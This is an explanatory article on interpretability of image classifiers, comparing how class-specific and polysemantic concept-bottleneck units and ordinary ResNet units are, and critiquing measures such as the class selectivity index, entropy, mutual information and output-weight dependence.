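# Class-specificity of concept units and ordinary features in image classifiers, and what polysemantic units mean for interpretability

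## Units, concepts and classes in an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that labels a picture by choosing from a fixed list of classes. ImageNet, a photograph collection that researchers use to train and test many classifiers, has 1,000 classes, including burrito, race car and over a hundred breeds of dog. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which choose a label through a long series of simple calculations. The constants in those calculations, called weights, are set by training on labelled pictures rather than by a programmer. Nobody therefore knows beforehand what the numbers in the middle of the calculation represent, and interpretability research tries to find out.

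One way round the problem is to design a classifier in which part of the network scores named properties that a person would recognise, such as a red belly or a hooked bill, and the rest works out the class from those scores. A unit in a classifier can respond to few classes but many concepts, or the reverse. People often mix these two counts when they say that the units of a model with named properties each switch on for a few classes, while the units of an ordinary network respond to many classes and to unrelated things.

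### One image, from pixels to a class score

A picture of a red fox enters the network as a grid of pixels and passes through a stack of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. In a convolutional network, a layer consists of channels. Each channel applies one small filter at every position of the grid and produces a map of numbers called activations, which are high where the filter's pattern is present and low elsewhere. A "unit" is either a channel or, in a layer without maps, a single neuron. Researchers usually average a channel's activations over all positions to get one number per image.

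Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, set out the last steps in a form that many networks share. Their version of GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, has 1,024 channels in its last hidden layer (the last one before the output), each with a map of 14 by 14 positions. The network first collapses each map into a single number. This step has the name global average pooling and goes back to *Network In Network* (2013). After it, the fox is a list of 1,024 numbers. In ResNet-50, the network on which Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, report their main results, the list has 2,048 entries. The rest is short enough to write down:

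$$F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y), \qquad S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k, \qquad P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(S_{c'})}$$

Here $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of unit $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and $F_k$ is its pooled value. (Zhou and colleagues write $F_k$ as a sum, although the operation is called average pooling. This only multiplies every pooled value by 196, the number of positions.) The weight $w_k^c$ connects unit $k$ to class $c$, $S_c$ is the score of the class, and the last formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. The formula for $S_c$ is the linear layer, which for 1,024 units and 1,000 classes has just over a million weights, one for each pair of unit and class.

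A unit can be useful to a classifier without identifying any class. Suppose one unit responds to fox heads and has a pooled value of 3 for a photograph, while another responds to fur and has a value of 4. If their weights for the class "red fox" are 2 and 1, together they add 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 to its score. For "tabby cat" the weights might be −1 and 1, which gives 1, and for "race car" 0 and −1, which gives −4. The fur unit adds 4 to both the fox and cat scores, so it doesn't help separate those two classes, but it helps separate both from the car, whose score it lowers by 4.

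Zhou and colleagues call the weight the importance of a unit for a class. A unit can be important for a class even if images of that class never activate it. In the example, photographs of race cars never activate the fur unit, but its weight for "race car" lowers that score whenever fur is in the picture.

Ordinary units are the hidden units of a network trained only to predict class labels. Training rewards such a network only for ranking the right class first, and nobody specifies what any unit in its last hidden layer should stand for.

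*Network In Network* had no weighted layer at the end. Its last layer produced one map for each class, and the pooled values went straight into the softmax. This made every unit in that layer a class detector, which is a unit that in effect recognises one whole class rather than a part or attribute of it. The paper describes these maps as "confidence maps of concepts (categories)", treating "concept" and "category" as synonyms. That causes no confusion in a layer with one unit per class, but elsewhere concepts and classes need separate words, because many classes share a concept such as fur, and a class such as red fox has many properties.

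### What a concept bottleneck changes

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived an older idea and gave it its present name. One part of the network, $g$, turns the image $x$ into $k$ concept scores. A second part, $f$, makes the prediction from those scores alone, so that $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. To convert an existing network, one resizes a layer to have one unit per concept and adds a training penalty for unit scores that disagree with the concept annotations. The layer then consists of concept units, each designed to detect one human-understandable property.

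The best-known test case for concept bottleneck models is a set of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. The bottleneck has 112 units, for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and a single linear layer computes the species from them. An ordinary classifier has the same kind of linear layer, but here the inputs have names and a person can correct them. If the model has the wing colour wrong, the user corrects the score and the linear layer recomputes the species.

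The bottleneck model was less accurate than the ordinary network, by an amount that depended on how it was trained. When Koh and colleagues trained both parts together, the model misclassified 19.9% of the test birds, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. When they trained the concept part by itself, the error was about 24%. They also fitted a linear formula to a late layer of the already trained ordinary network to predict the 112 attributes. Its F1 score (a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, with 1 as the maximum) was 0.77, against 0.92 for the bottleneck. The ordinary network had evidently learned a good deal about wings and beaks without being trained to identify them, though extracting that information required combinations of units.

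The labels in this experiment shape what a concept unit learns. Crowdworkers had annotated each photograph, not always consistently, and Koh and colleagues cleaned up the annotations by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as black-winged. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had. These labels therefore train each unit to give the same output for all photographs of a species and to be on for at least ten species.

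Such annotations are expensive, and later designs get their concepts from other sources. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes an earlier label-free version that used the language model GPT-3 to write descriptions for each class and then trained the concept layer to match them.

The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes the common core of concept bottleneck models as one unique neuron for every concept. This is the intended design, but standard training requires only that one can predict the concept from the unit, so a unit labelled with a concept may also carry other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore describes a "minimal" alternative, in which one must also be able to predict the unit from the concept.

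### Counting classes and counting concepts

A unit is class-specific if it is active for one or a few classes and inactive for the rest, and shared if it is active for many. What counts as "few" is a convention, and later formulas replace the word with a number. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a unit that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

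The fox-head and fur units are hypothetical, but researchers have found units much like the fur unit in real networks. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) lists the four units most relevant to the class "strawberry" at an intermediate layer of GoogLeNet. One responds to red objects, one to dotted objects, one to objects with bumps, and one to triangular natural objects. Each has a simple description, but none is specific to strawberries.

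For a unit that mixes concepts there is a ResNet-50 channel that responds to burritos and to dog bodies, which Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, report. The four kinds of unit fit into a table:

| | One concept (monosemantic) | Several unrelated concepts (polysemantic) |
|---|---|---|
| Few classes (class-specific) | Fox heads | Burritos and dog bodies, if only a few breeds set the unit off |
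| Many classes (shared) | Fur | Cat faces, cat legs and car fronts |

The "if" is there because Görgün and colleagues did not count how many classes activate the channel. If the bodies of all breeds activate it, the channel responds to more than a hundred classes and belongs in the row below.

A count of the classes a unit responds to cannot show that the unit is polysemantic. A fur unit responds to dogs, cats, foxes and bears because all of them have fur. Someone who saw only the count, which would be well over a hundred classes, might conclude that the unit had no clear meaning, even though the word "fur" describes it. The count also depends on how finely the dataset divides its classes. If the dog breeds were merged into a single class "dog", the fur unit would lose a hundred classes or more without a change in any activation. ImageNet has four fox classes, so even the fox-head unit may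 respond to four classes there, but to only one in a dataset with a single "fox" class.

A low class count does not prove that a unit represents a single concept, either. Görgün and colleagues show another channel that responds to abacuses and bell peppers. Each is a single ImageNet class, so a unit that was on for exactly these two would look about as class-specific as the fox-head unit. A unit could even be on for only one class and still be mixed, for example if it responds to the animal in some photographs and to the snow behind it in others.

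Counting the concepts a unit responds to requires looking at what in the images activates it and judging whether those things belong together. I don't think this judgement can be avoided entirely.

 A unit that looks mixed may follow a single property for which people happen to have no word.

Researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, either with one unit or with a direction, which is a fixed combination of several units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as the representation of more features than a network has dimensions. Superposition is one proposed explanation of polysemantic units, not another name for them.

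The word "specific" sometimes also means class-consistent. A unit is class-consistent if, for each class, it is on for nearly all images or off for nearly all of them, regardless of how many classes it is on for. The majority vote over bird attributes produces labels with this property. A black-wing unit that matched its labels perfectly would be on for every photograph of every black-winged species, so it would be both class-consistent and shared across classes.

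### The common claim, taken apart

The claim that concept units are class-specific while ordinary units are spread out contains at least six questions:

1. How many classes switch a unit on?
2. Does the unit behave the same way for all images of a class?
3. How many unrelated concepts does it respond to?
4. How many class scores depend on it, through the weights of the last layer?
5. Does one unit hold the concept, or does it take a combination of several?
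6. If concept units and ordinary units differ, does the bottleneck cause the difference, or does it come from the choice of concepts, of the layer, or of the threshold above which a unit counts as on?

"Spread out" is ambiguous because it can mean that a unit responds to many classes or that a concept is represented across many units. According to Wehrheim and colleagues, it is still debated whether networks represent concepts in individual units or across many of them. In either case, a given unit could respond to one class or to many.

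A recent version of the claim depends heavily on how its terms are defined. In *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) train a classifier whose last hidden units end up as zeros and ones. The units form during training without any supplied concepts, and a language model names them afterwards. The researchers require these units to have "class specificity", but define it as being consistently on or consistently off for images of the same class, which is class consistency.

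To test this, Park and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and computed the share of deer images for which each unit was on. In their model, the shares clustered near 0 and near 1. In an ordinary network of the same architecture they did not, even though the thresholds for "on" gave each unit a matching overall rate of activation. This is fair evidence that their units are more class-consistent than ordinary ones, at least for deer. But it is also evidence against the idea that the units are active for only a few classes, because the shares divided almost evenly between the two ends, so about half of the units were on for deer. If the other nine classes look similar, the average unit is on for about five of the ten classes.

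The same holds for a unit that Park and colleagues examine in a model for the 200 bird species. Unit 135 is on for woodland birds and off for birds of the water and the air, with many species on either side. A language model named the unit from two lists of species, those that switch it on and those that don't, without seeing any pictures. Park and colleagues find that the name fits the sample images well. But a language model can probably find some theme in almost any division of 200 birds into two groups, so the name alone is weak evidence that the unit responds to one concept.

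## Ways to measure how class-specific a unit is

Researchers can use a formula to measure whether a unit responds to few classes or many, without naming the unit. They use at least six such formulas, and the same unit can look highly class-specific by one and widely shared by another.

Three imaginary units help show why. CIFAR-10 has ten equally sized classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Suppose a "fur" unit has an activation of 1 for every image of a cat, deer, dog or horse and 0 for every other image. A "deer" unit does the same for deer, and a "frog or truck" unit does the same for frogs and trucks. Real units are never this tidy, but we know exactly what these three respond to. The fur and deer units each respond to one concept, while the frog or truck unit responds to two unrelated ones.

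### Measures based on a unit's activations

The best-known measure is the class selectivity index. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, modelled it on similar indices in neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation across all other classes. The index is 0 if the mean is the same for every class and 1 if only one class activates the unit. The deer unit has an index of 1. The fur unit has a mean of 1 for its top class and for three of the other nine classes, so $\mu_{-max}$ is 1/3 and the index is (2/3)/(4/3) = 0.5. For the frog-or-truck unit, $\mu_{-max}$ is 1/9 and the index is 0.8.

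For an ideal unit that is on for $m$ out of $C$ classes, the index is $(C-m)/(C+m-2)$. The index depends on the number of classes in the dataset as well as on the unit, so it is a mistake to compare indices between datasets with different numbers of classes. An ideal unit with an index of 0.5 is on for 4 of the 10 classes in CIFAR-10, but for 334 of the 1,000 in ImageNet. A fur unit that was on for 100 ImageNet classes would have an index of 0.82, slightly above the frog-or-truck unit's value on CIFAR-10.

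The index also reduces a unit's activations to two means. A unit with an activation of 1 for dogs and 1/3 for each of the other nine classes gets exactly 0.5, the same as the fur unit, although it is active for every class. A unit with an activation of 10 for every dog and 9 for every other image gets only 0.05, even though a threshold at 9.5 would separate the dogs perfectly. The index is guaranteed to fall between 0 and 1 only if activations are never negative. The hidden layers that Morcos and colleagues studied set negative values to zero, but some concept layers allow negative activations. With means of 1 and −0.5, the formula gives 3.

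Concept-label entropy uses the activations for all classes. If $A_c$ is the unit's total activation over the images of class $c$, then

$$p_c = \frac{A_c}{\sum_{c'} A_{c'}}, \qquad H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The entropy is 0 if all the activation comes from one class, and reaches its maximum of $\ln C$ if it comes equally from all $C$ classes. This maximum is about 2.3 for CIFAR-10 and 6.9 for ImageNet. The deer unit has an entropy of 0, the frog-or-truck unit $\ln 2$ ≈ 0.69, and the fur unit $\ln 4$ ≈ 1.39. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy converts it to a number of classes, here 1, 2 and 4, which is easier to read. Since $A_c$ is a total, classes with more images count for more, so each class should have the same number of images.

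The weakness of entropy is its sensitivity to faint activations. If a unit on ImageNet has a mean activation of 10 for one class and 0.1 for each of the other 999, its selectivity index is 0.98, close to the maximum. But the faint activations add up to about ten times the strong one, so the entropy is 6.58, which corresponds to about 720 classes. Whether this unit is class-specific depends on whether the rest of the network uses activations of 0.1, which neither formula measures.

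Mutual information measures how much the unit's activation $A$ reduces uncertainty about the class label $Y$:

$$I(A;Y) = \sum_{a,y} p(a,y) \ln \frac{p(a,y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is 0 if the activation carries no information about the class. It can't exceed $\ln C$ when the classes are equally common, and for a unit that is only ever on or off it can't exceed $\ln 2$ ≈ 0.69. The fur unit has 0.67, the frog-or-truck unit 0.50 and the deer unit 0.33, which is the reverse of their order on the index. Mutual information is highest for an on/off unit that splits the classes into two halves, and the fur unit comes close to that. A unit that was on for everything except deer would have the same mutual information as the deer unit. For units with graded activations, one usually has to sort the values into bins, and the result is too high when there are many bins and few images per class.

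High mutual information therefore doesn't show that a unit is class-specific. Morcos and colleagues used it as a contrast to their index because a unit with a little information about every class can have high mutual information but a low index. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization, a common step that rescales a channel's values during training, the channels' selectivity fell but their mutual information rose.

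The last measure in this group is the share of a class's images that switch the unit on, which can be computed once there is a threshold $t$ for "on":

$$q_c = \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{x \in c} \mathbf{1}[a(x) > t]$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of images in class $c$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each class has one share, between 0 and 1. The number of classes with a high share shows how specific the unit is. If every share is close to 0 or 1, the unit is class-consistent, a property Park and colleagues tested for deer images. All three ideal units are perfectly class-consistent, but so is a useless unit that is always on.

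A unit that rarely activates can also look consistent. If it activates at random for 2% of all images, its share is about 0.02 in every class, and a histogram would put all of these shares in the bar next to 0. It therefore matters that Park and colleagues gave the ordinary network's units the same overall activation rates as the units in their own network. Otherwise, the network with the less active units would have had an advantage.

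| Ideal unit | Concepts | Classes | Selectivity index | Entropy | Mutual information | Class-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Deer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Frog or truck | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.50 | Yes |

The mixed unit scores as more class-specific than the clean fur unit on both the index and the entropy. Neither measure accounts for concepts, and Morcos and colleagues state that they did not examine selectivity for features.

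Changing the labels can even reverse which of two units looks more specific. Suppose we merge cat, deer, dog and horse into one class, "furry animal", leaving seven classes. The fur unit's index rises to 1, and the frog-or-truck unit's index falls to 0.71 if each class counts equally. The clean fur unit now looks more specific than the mixed frog-or-truck unit, although no activation has changed. The deer unit keeps its index of 1, but it is now on for only a quarter of the images in its class and is no longer class-consistent.

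### The test on AlexNet

Unlike the ideal units, real units can respond strongly to some images of a class but not to others. Gale, Martin and colleagues tested how this affects the common measures in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020). They computed several of the measures for a large set of units in AlexNet, a 2012 network that classifies ImageNet photographs, and compared the results with the hit rates and false alarms that one would use to judge any other detector.

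Measures of class-specificity include the class selectivity index, precision and localist selectivity. Precision is the share of the images that most strongly activate a unit that belong to a single category. Localist selectivity, the strictest measure, requires every image of one class to activate the unit more than any image from outside the class.

Precision and the selectivity index both gave misleadingly high values. The units that scored best on them missed many images of the class they supposedly detected, responded to many images of other classes, or both. An earlier conference paper from the same project, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, found no fully localist unit in AlexNet, although previous work had found such units in recurrent networks, which process sequences. Gale and colleagues then looked at units that other researchers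 had described as object detectors in two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. These units also had poor hit rates and many false alarms.

A unit can get a perfect score on either measure and still fail to distinguish most images of a class from other images. If a class has 1,300 images, and the 100 images that activate a unit most all belong to it, the unit's precision is 100%, but the other 1,200 may activate it no more than pictures of anything else. Similarly, a unit that is on for one school bus in twenty and for nothing else has an index of 1 but misses 95% of school buses.

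A unit can also have a high index when most of the images that activate it are from other classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 per class. A unit could have an activation of 10 for all 50 images of its best class and for 10% of the remaining images, and 0 for the rest. Its mean activation would be 10 for its best class and 1 for the remaining images, which gives an index of 0.82. But 10% of the remaining images is 4,995, so 99% of the images that activate the unit would be from other classes.

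The false-alarm rates above 99% that Gale and colleagues report are the share of above-threshold images that lie outside the class. The usual false-positive rate is the share of outside images that lie above the threshold, which is only 10% for the imaginary unit. The two measures differ so much because, with a thousand classes, nearly all images lie outside any given one, so even a unit that separates its class rather well will respond mostly to images from other classes.

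For AlexNet, Gale and colleagues used only images that the network had classified correctly. These images are probably easier than average, which should have made the units look like better detectors, so the negative result is more convincing. But they tested whether a unit detects a whole object class, and a unit that detected fur perfectly would fail that test. The result is good evidence that the units with the highest selectivity scores are not class detectors, but it doesn't show that those units lack a clear meaning.

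### Measures based on the output

The activation measures all ignore what the network does with a unit. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, propose a measure that takes the output weights into account. Q-SENN is a classifier that bases each class on about five features, with weights that are all of the same size and either positive or negative. To estimate how class-specific its features are, they calculate the dependence $\gamma$, the average share of a prediction that comes from its most important feature. With $w_j^{c}$ as the weight from unit $j$ to class $c$, $F_j$ as the pooled value of the unit and $\hat{c}_i$ as the class that the model predicts for image $i$,

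$$e_{ij} = \left| w_j^{\hat{c}_i} F_j(x_i) \right|, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max_j e_{ij}}{\sum_j e_{ij}}$$

In the red fox example from the previous section, the fox-head unit added 6 to the score for "red fox" and the fur unit added 4. The share for that image is 6/10, and $\gamma$ is the average of these shares over all $N$ images. If a model has class detectors, one unit should contribute most of each prediction. Because $\gamma$ uses absolute values, evidence against the predicted class counts as much as evidence for it.

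The measure has a floor that depends on the output layer. If $k$ features contribute to a prediction ($k$ is a count here), none of the contributions is larger than the largest one, so their sum is at most $k$ times the largest:

$$\sum_j e_{ij} \le k \max_j e_{ij} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\max_j e_{ij}}{\sum_j e_{ij}} \ge \frac{1}{k}$$

The share falls to $1/k$ only if all contributions are equal. With five features per class, $\gamma$ can't fall below 20%, no matter how many classes use those features. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 and a dense output layer, which connects every feature to every class, the minimum is about 0.05%.

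The two kinds of model therefore can't be compared by their $\gamma$. On the bird photographs, Norrenbrock and colleagues report 30.0% for Q-SENN and 10.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Q-SENN's value is one and a half times its floor, while the ResNet-50's is more than 200 times its own, so the roughly threefold difference in $\gamma$ doesn't show that Q-SENN's features are three times as class-specific. Norrenbrock and colleagues note that a dense layer often leads to a low $\gamma$, and they mark the dense models in their comparison as not reasonably comparable with the sparse ones.

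Dividing $\gamma$ by the floor doesn't fix this, because the ratio has a different maximum for each model (5 for one, 2,048 for the other). It is better to compare models with the same number of contributing features. Norrenbrock and colleagues report such a comparison between two published sets of weights for the same ResNet-50, both with dense output layers. One has a $\gamma$ of 3% and the other 44%, a difference the floor can't explain.

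Even then, $\gamma$ measures how concentrated the predictions are, which is related to class specificity but isn't the same. If a network had five identical deer detectors with equal weights, each would contribute 20% to the prediction "deer". That is the lowest possible value for five features, although each responds to a single class. Conversely, a fur unit might supply 80% of the score for cats, deer, dogs and horses, with small contributions from other units to tell the four apart. Then $\gamma$ would be 80% for all these images, although four classes share the unit.

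A more direct way to find out which classes depend on a unit is to alter its activation and see what happens to the class probabilities:

$$\Delta P_c = \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{x \in c} \left[ P_c(x;\ \text{unit altered}) - P_c(x) \right]$$

The result lies between −1 and 1 for each class. A unit is class-specific by this measure if the change is large for one class or a few. Unlike the activation measures, this one can detect the fur unit's negative weight for "race car", but only if the experimenter raises the unit's activation. Setting the activation to zero for a race car changes nothing, because it is already zero.

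Wehrheim and colleagues applied this idea to all 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50. They altered one unit at a time, used an image generator to produce a picture that matched the altered activations, and ran the classifier on that picture. They did this for 100 generated images from each of five dog breeds, and counted a unit as relevant to a breed if the average change in probability was above 0.15. Some units were relevant to one breed and a few to several, but none to the border collie.

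Units may still respond to border collies without passing the cut-off. The evidence for the breed may be spread over so many units that no single one is decisive. The softmax also shrinks changes in probability when the classifier is already confident. Suppose there are only two classes, and altering a unit lowers the right class's score by 5 points. If that class was ahead by 10 points, its probability falls from 99.995% to 99.3%. If it was ahead by 1 point, its probability falls from 73% to 2%. Only the second change would pass the cut-off, although the unit and its weight are the same in both cases.

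The result also depends on how the experimenter alters the unit. To remove a unit's influence, Morcos and colleagues tried setting its activation to zero and setting it to its average over the dataset. Perhaps surprisingly, using the average reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 considerably more than using zero.

### Thresholds, averages and the choice of images

Most of these numbers also depend on choices that the formulas leave open, most obviously the threshold for counting a unit as "on". Zero works badly with pooled channels, because a pooled value is above zero if any single position is. It seems a natural threshold only because many networks set negative values to zero anyway. On a 14 by 14 map, if each position independently had a 2% chance of a stray activation, 98% of images would count as switching the channel on. Neighbouring positions aren't independent in practice, so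 the real figure would be lower, but stray activations would still inflate it.

A stricter threshold makes units look more class-specific. Some researchers count a unit as on only for the small share of images that activate it most, say the top 1%. On ImageNet's validation set that is 500 images. Since each class has 50, the unit can be on for at least half the images of no more than 20 classes. This limit applies even to a fur unit that responds equally well to more than a hundred breeds of dog. A study with a strict threshold may therefore find class-specific units where a study with a threshold of zero finds shared ones, even if the networks are identical.

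Averaging over positions makes the result depend on the size of the object. An activation of 49 at one position of a 7 by 7 map has the same average as an activation of 1 at every position, so the average can't distinguish a strong response to a small area from a weak response to the whole picture. It also tends to be higher for classes that photographers shoot from close up. Suppose fur covers 60% of the picture in photographs of cats and dogs but only 15% in those of deer and horses, and the fur unit is on exactly where the fur is. Its class means are then 0.6 and 0.15, and its selectivity index rises from 0.5 to 0.71, even though it detects fur perfectly in all four animals. Taking the maximum over positions would avoid this, but one stray activation would then count as much as a whole animal.

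The images used to probe a unit limit what researchers can find. On a dataset without frogs, the frog-or-truck unit would look like a perfect truck detector. Wehrheim and colleagues compared five dog breeds, so some of the units they found relevant to only one breed might well matter to other dogs too. Some methods extract a separate set of concepts for each class, which *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) criticises because it gives a limited view of what classes share. If the entropy of such a concept is measured using only images of its own class, it will always be zero, even for a concept such as "wheel" that several classes share.

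Near-duplicate classes affect some measures far more than others. ImageNet has three classes of bus, which matters for the tests by Gale and colleagues. An ideal bus unit that was on for all three would have a selectivity index of 0.996, almost the same as a unit for school buses alone. Its entropy would be 1.10, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 6.9. But if it were used to detect school buses, two thirds of its activations would be false alarms. A unit that was on for exactly 100 dog breeds, including pugs, would have an index of 0.82 and an entropy of 4.6, and if it were used to detect pugs, 99% of its activations would be false alarms.

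## How widely ordinary units are shared across classes

Units in the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier usually respond to many classes, but training can greatly change how many, even with the same architecture and photographs.

In an early search for class-specific units in 2015, Zhou and colleagues ranked the units of a modified AlexNet for each class by output weight alone, then examined the images that activated the top three. Units that responded to dog faces and body fur ranked high for the Lakeland terrier. In a version trained on scenes, units that responded to sofas, tables and fireplaces ranked high for "living room", and units that responded to blackboards, chairs and tables ranked high for "classroom".

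Zhou and colleagues call these "class-specific units", meaning the units that matter most for a class, even if they also respond to other classes. Nearly all of ImageNet's dog breeds have a face and fur, so a unit that detects either could matter for many breeds. A ranking can't show that a unit is exclusive to one class, because every class has a top three whatever the units respond to. With 1,000 classes there are 3,000 top-three places, so in a layer of 1,024 units the average unit is in the top three for about three classes.

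According to Zhou and colleagues, units become more discriminative in deeper layers, where they detect objects and scenes rather than textures and materials. The strawberry units from an intermediate layer of GoogLeNet fit this pattern. But a more discriminative unit can still help identify several classes, as a table unit does for living rooms and classrooms.

In 2024, Wehrheim and colleagues found some units in ResNet-50 that were relevant to a single dog breed and a few that several breeds shared. The most widely shared unit changed the dog's colour and snout length in the generated pictures. It strongly affected the probabilities of four of the five breeds and could change the predicted class. The network used similar units for the chihuahua, Weimaraner and pug, but the schnauzer and the border collie each had a distinct pattern.

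A measurement of the whole layer comes from Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*. Their score, class-independence, uses the same class shares $p_c$ as the entropy, after subtracting each unit's lowest activation:

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_c p_c^{(j)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of units, and $p_c^{(j)}$ is the share of unit $j$'s total activation that comes from class $c$. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, $\tau$ is 99.4%, so the class that contributes most to a unit's activation accounts for only 0.6% of it on average. That is about six times the 0.1% that an even spread over 1,000 classes would give. On the 200 bird species, the top class accounts for 2.0%, four times an even share.

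A unit that was equally active for 167 classes and inactive for the rest would also get 0.6% of its activation from its best class. So would a unit with an activation of 10 for twenty classes and 1.5 for the other 980, which would look fairly class-specific with a threshold of 5. The score therefore rules out a layer of clean class detectors, but it can't show how many classes activate a typical unit.

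### Two sets of weights for the same network

Torchvision, a public library of trained image models, offers two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50, called V1 and V2. The main known difference between them is the training recipe. *B-cosification* (2024) describes the V2 weights as trained for longer and with more augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images).

In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock and colleagues compared the two sets to check their dependence measure $\gamma$, the average share of a prediction that comes from its most important feature. They also kept the hidden layers fixed and fitted a new, sparse output layer with glm-saga, which penalises weights so that most become zero. The fitted layer therefore shows how few units each class needs.

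| | V1 weights | V2 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence $\gamma$ with the original output layer | 3% | 44% |
| Features per class in the sparse output layer | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Accuracy with the sparse output layer | 58% | 66% |

With V2 weights, the sparse layer uses about a quarter as many features per class but is 8 percentage points more accurate. It averages 1.1 features per class, so if every class keeps at least one, at most 100 of the 1,000 classes can have a second. For the other 900 or more, the score depends on a single unit. A fur unit wouldn't be enough, because the layer could distinguish two breeds that both relied on it alone only by how much fur it detected. For the layer to classify 66% of photographs correctly, most of the chosen units must respond much more strongly to their own class than to nearly all others.

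The two measurements support each other. Shared units that dominated many predictions could explain the 44% for V2, but they wouldn't allow an accurate classifier with 1.1 features per class. Duplicate detectors can't explain the 3% for V1 either, because that would take more than thirty equally strong detectors per class, and 2,048 units are enough for only two per class. The 99.4% class-independence also appears to have been measured on the V1 weights, since the network in that test has the same 76.1% accuracy as the V1 network in *Q-SENN*.

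Norrenbrock and colleagues conclude that the V2 features are "class detectors with no conceptual meaning". They are probably right that the units chosen by the sparse layer are class detectors. But at 1.1 features for each of 1,000 classes, the layer uses at most 1,100 of the 2,048 units, and the remaining 900 or more could well be shared across classes. "No conceptual meaning" also goes too far, because a unit that recognises red foxes does have a meaning and may be monosemantic. Such a unit explains very little, though, since the fact that it is on is hardly a reason for the answer "red fox".

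A result about "ordinary units" is therefore specific to the weights studied. Gale and colleagues found poor object detectors in networks from 2012 and 2014, but a ResNet-50 with V2 weights may well contain better ones.

### What further training does to the V1 weights

The V1 network's dependence may not stay low when training continues. In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock and colleagues also trained ordinary ResNet-50s on smaller datasets, starting from ImageNet weights, for 150 passes over about 6,000 to 8,000 photographs. The dependence was 22% for 196 car models and 24% for 100 aircraft types, compared with 3% on ImageNet. It was 10% for the bird species, but that is an average over five training runs with a standard deviation of 11 points, so it is a poor guide to any one network.

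All these networks have the same number of units, so the floor of $\gamma$ doesn't explain the rise. The smaller number of classes might explain it, because 2,048 units for 100 or 200 classes leave room for many detectors of each class alongside shared units.

In another test, Norrenbrock and colleagues looked for units with two clearly separate levels of activation, "on" and "off". They clustered each unit's activations over the training images and counted the units with exactly two clusters. On the bird photographs, 15% of the units in ResNet-50 met this criterion, compared with 17% in DenseNet-121 and 24% in Inception-v3, two other convolutional networks. When they also required each cluster to hold at least as many images as one class has, the percentages fell to 0.0%, 0.1% and 0.7%.

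They read this as evidence that the few on/off units of ordinary networks are class detectors. The ResNet-50 results fit that reading, since the "on" cluster was nearly always smaller than the largest class. But cluster size alone doesn't show which classes the images come from. A bird species has only about 30 training photographs, so a cluster of 25 images could come from one species or from 25 species photographed in the same unusual pose.

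The class-independence of 98.0% on birds limits how much of their activation such detectors could get from a single species. Suppose 15% of the units are detectors and the rest spread their activation evenly across the 200 species. For the average best-class share to be 2.0%, the detectors could get only about a tenth of their total activation from their best species. This is a rough estimate, because the two papers trained their networks on images of different sizes. A tenth is still compatible with a strong preference. A unit with an activation of 10 for one species and 0.45 for each of the other 199 gets 10% of its total from the first, but responds to it 22 times as strongly as to any other.

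### Why a training recipe might produce class detectors

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) lists label smoothing, along with augmentation, as a difference between the V1 and V2 recipes. Normally the training target is a probability of 1 for the right class and 0 for all others. Label smoothing takes a little from the right class and divides it equally among all classes. At a typical strength of 0.1 with 1,000 classes, the targets become 0.9001 and 0.0001. To match them exactly, the model must score the right class ln 9,001 ≈ 9.1 points above every wrong class and give all the wrong classes the same score.

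Label smoothing discourages shared units. For a photograph of a red fox, a fur unit raises the score of "tabby cat" above that of "race car". This difference hardly matters without smoothing once both probabilities are close to zero, but with smoothing it remains an error however high the "red fox" score is. A red fox detector avoids this error because it raises only the "red fox" score. However, other units could cancel the difference between the cat and car scores, so label smoothing makes class detectors more likely but not necessary.

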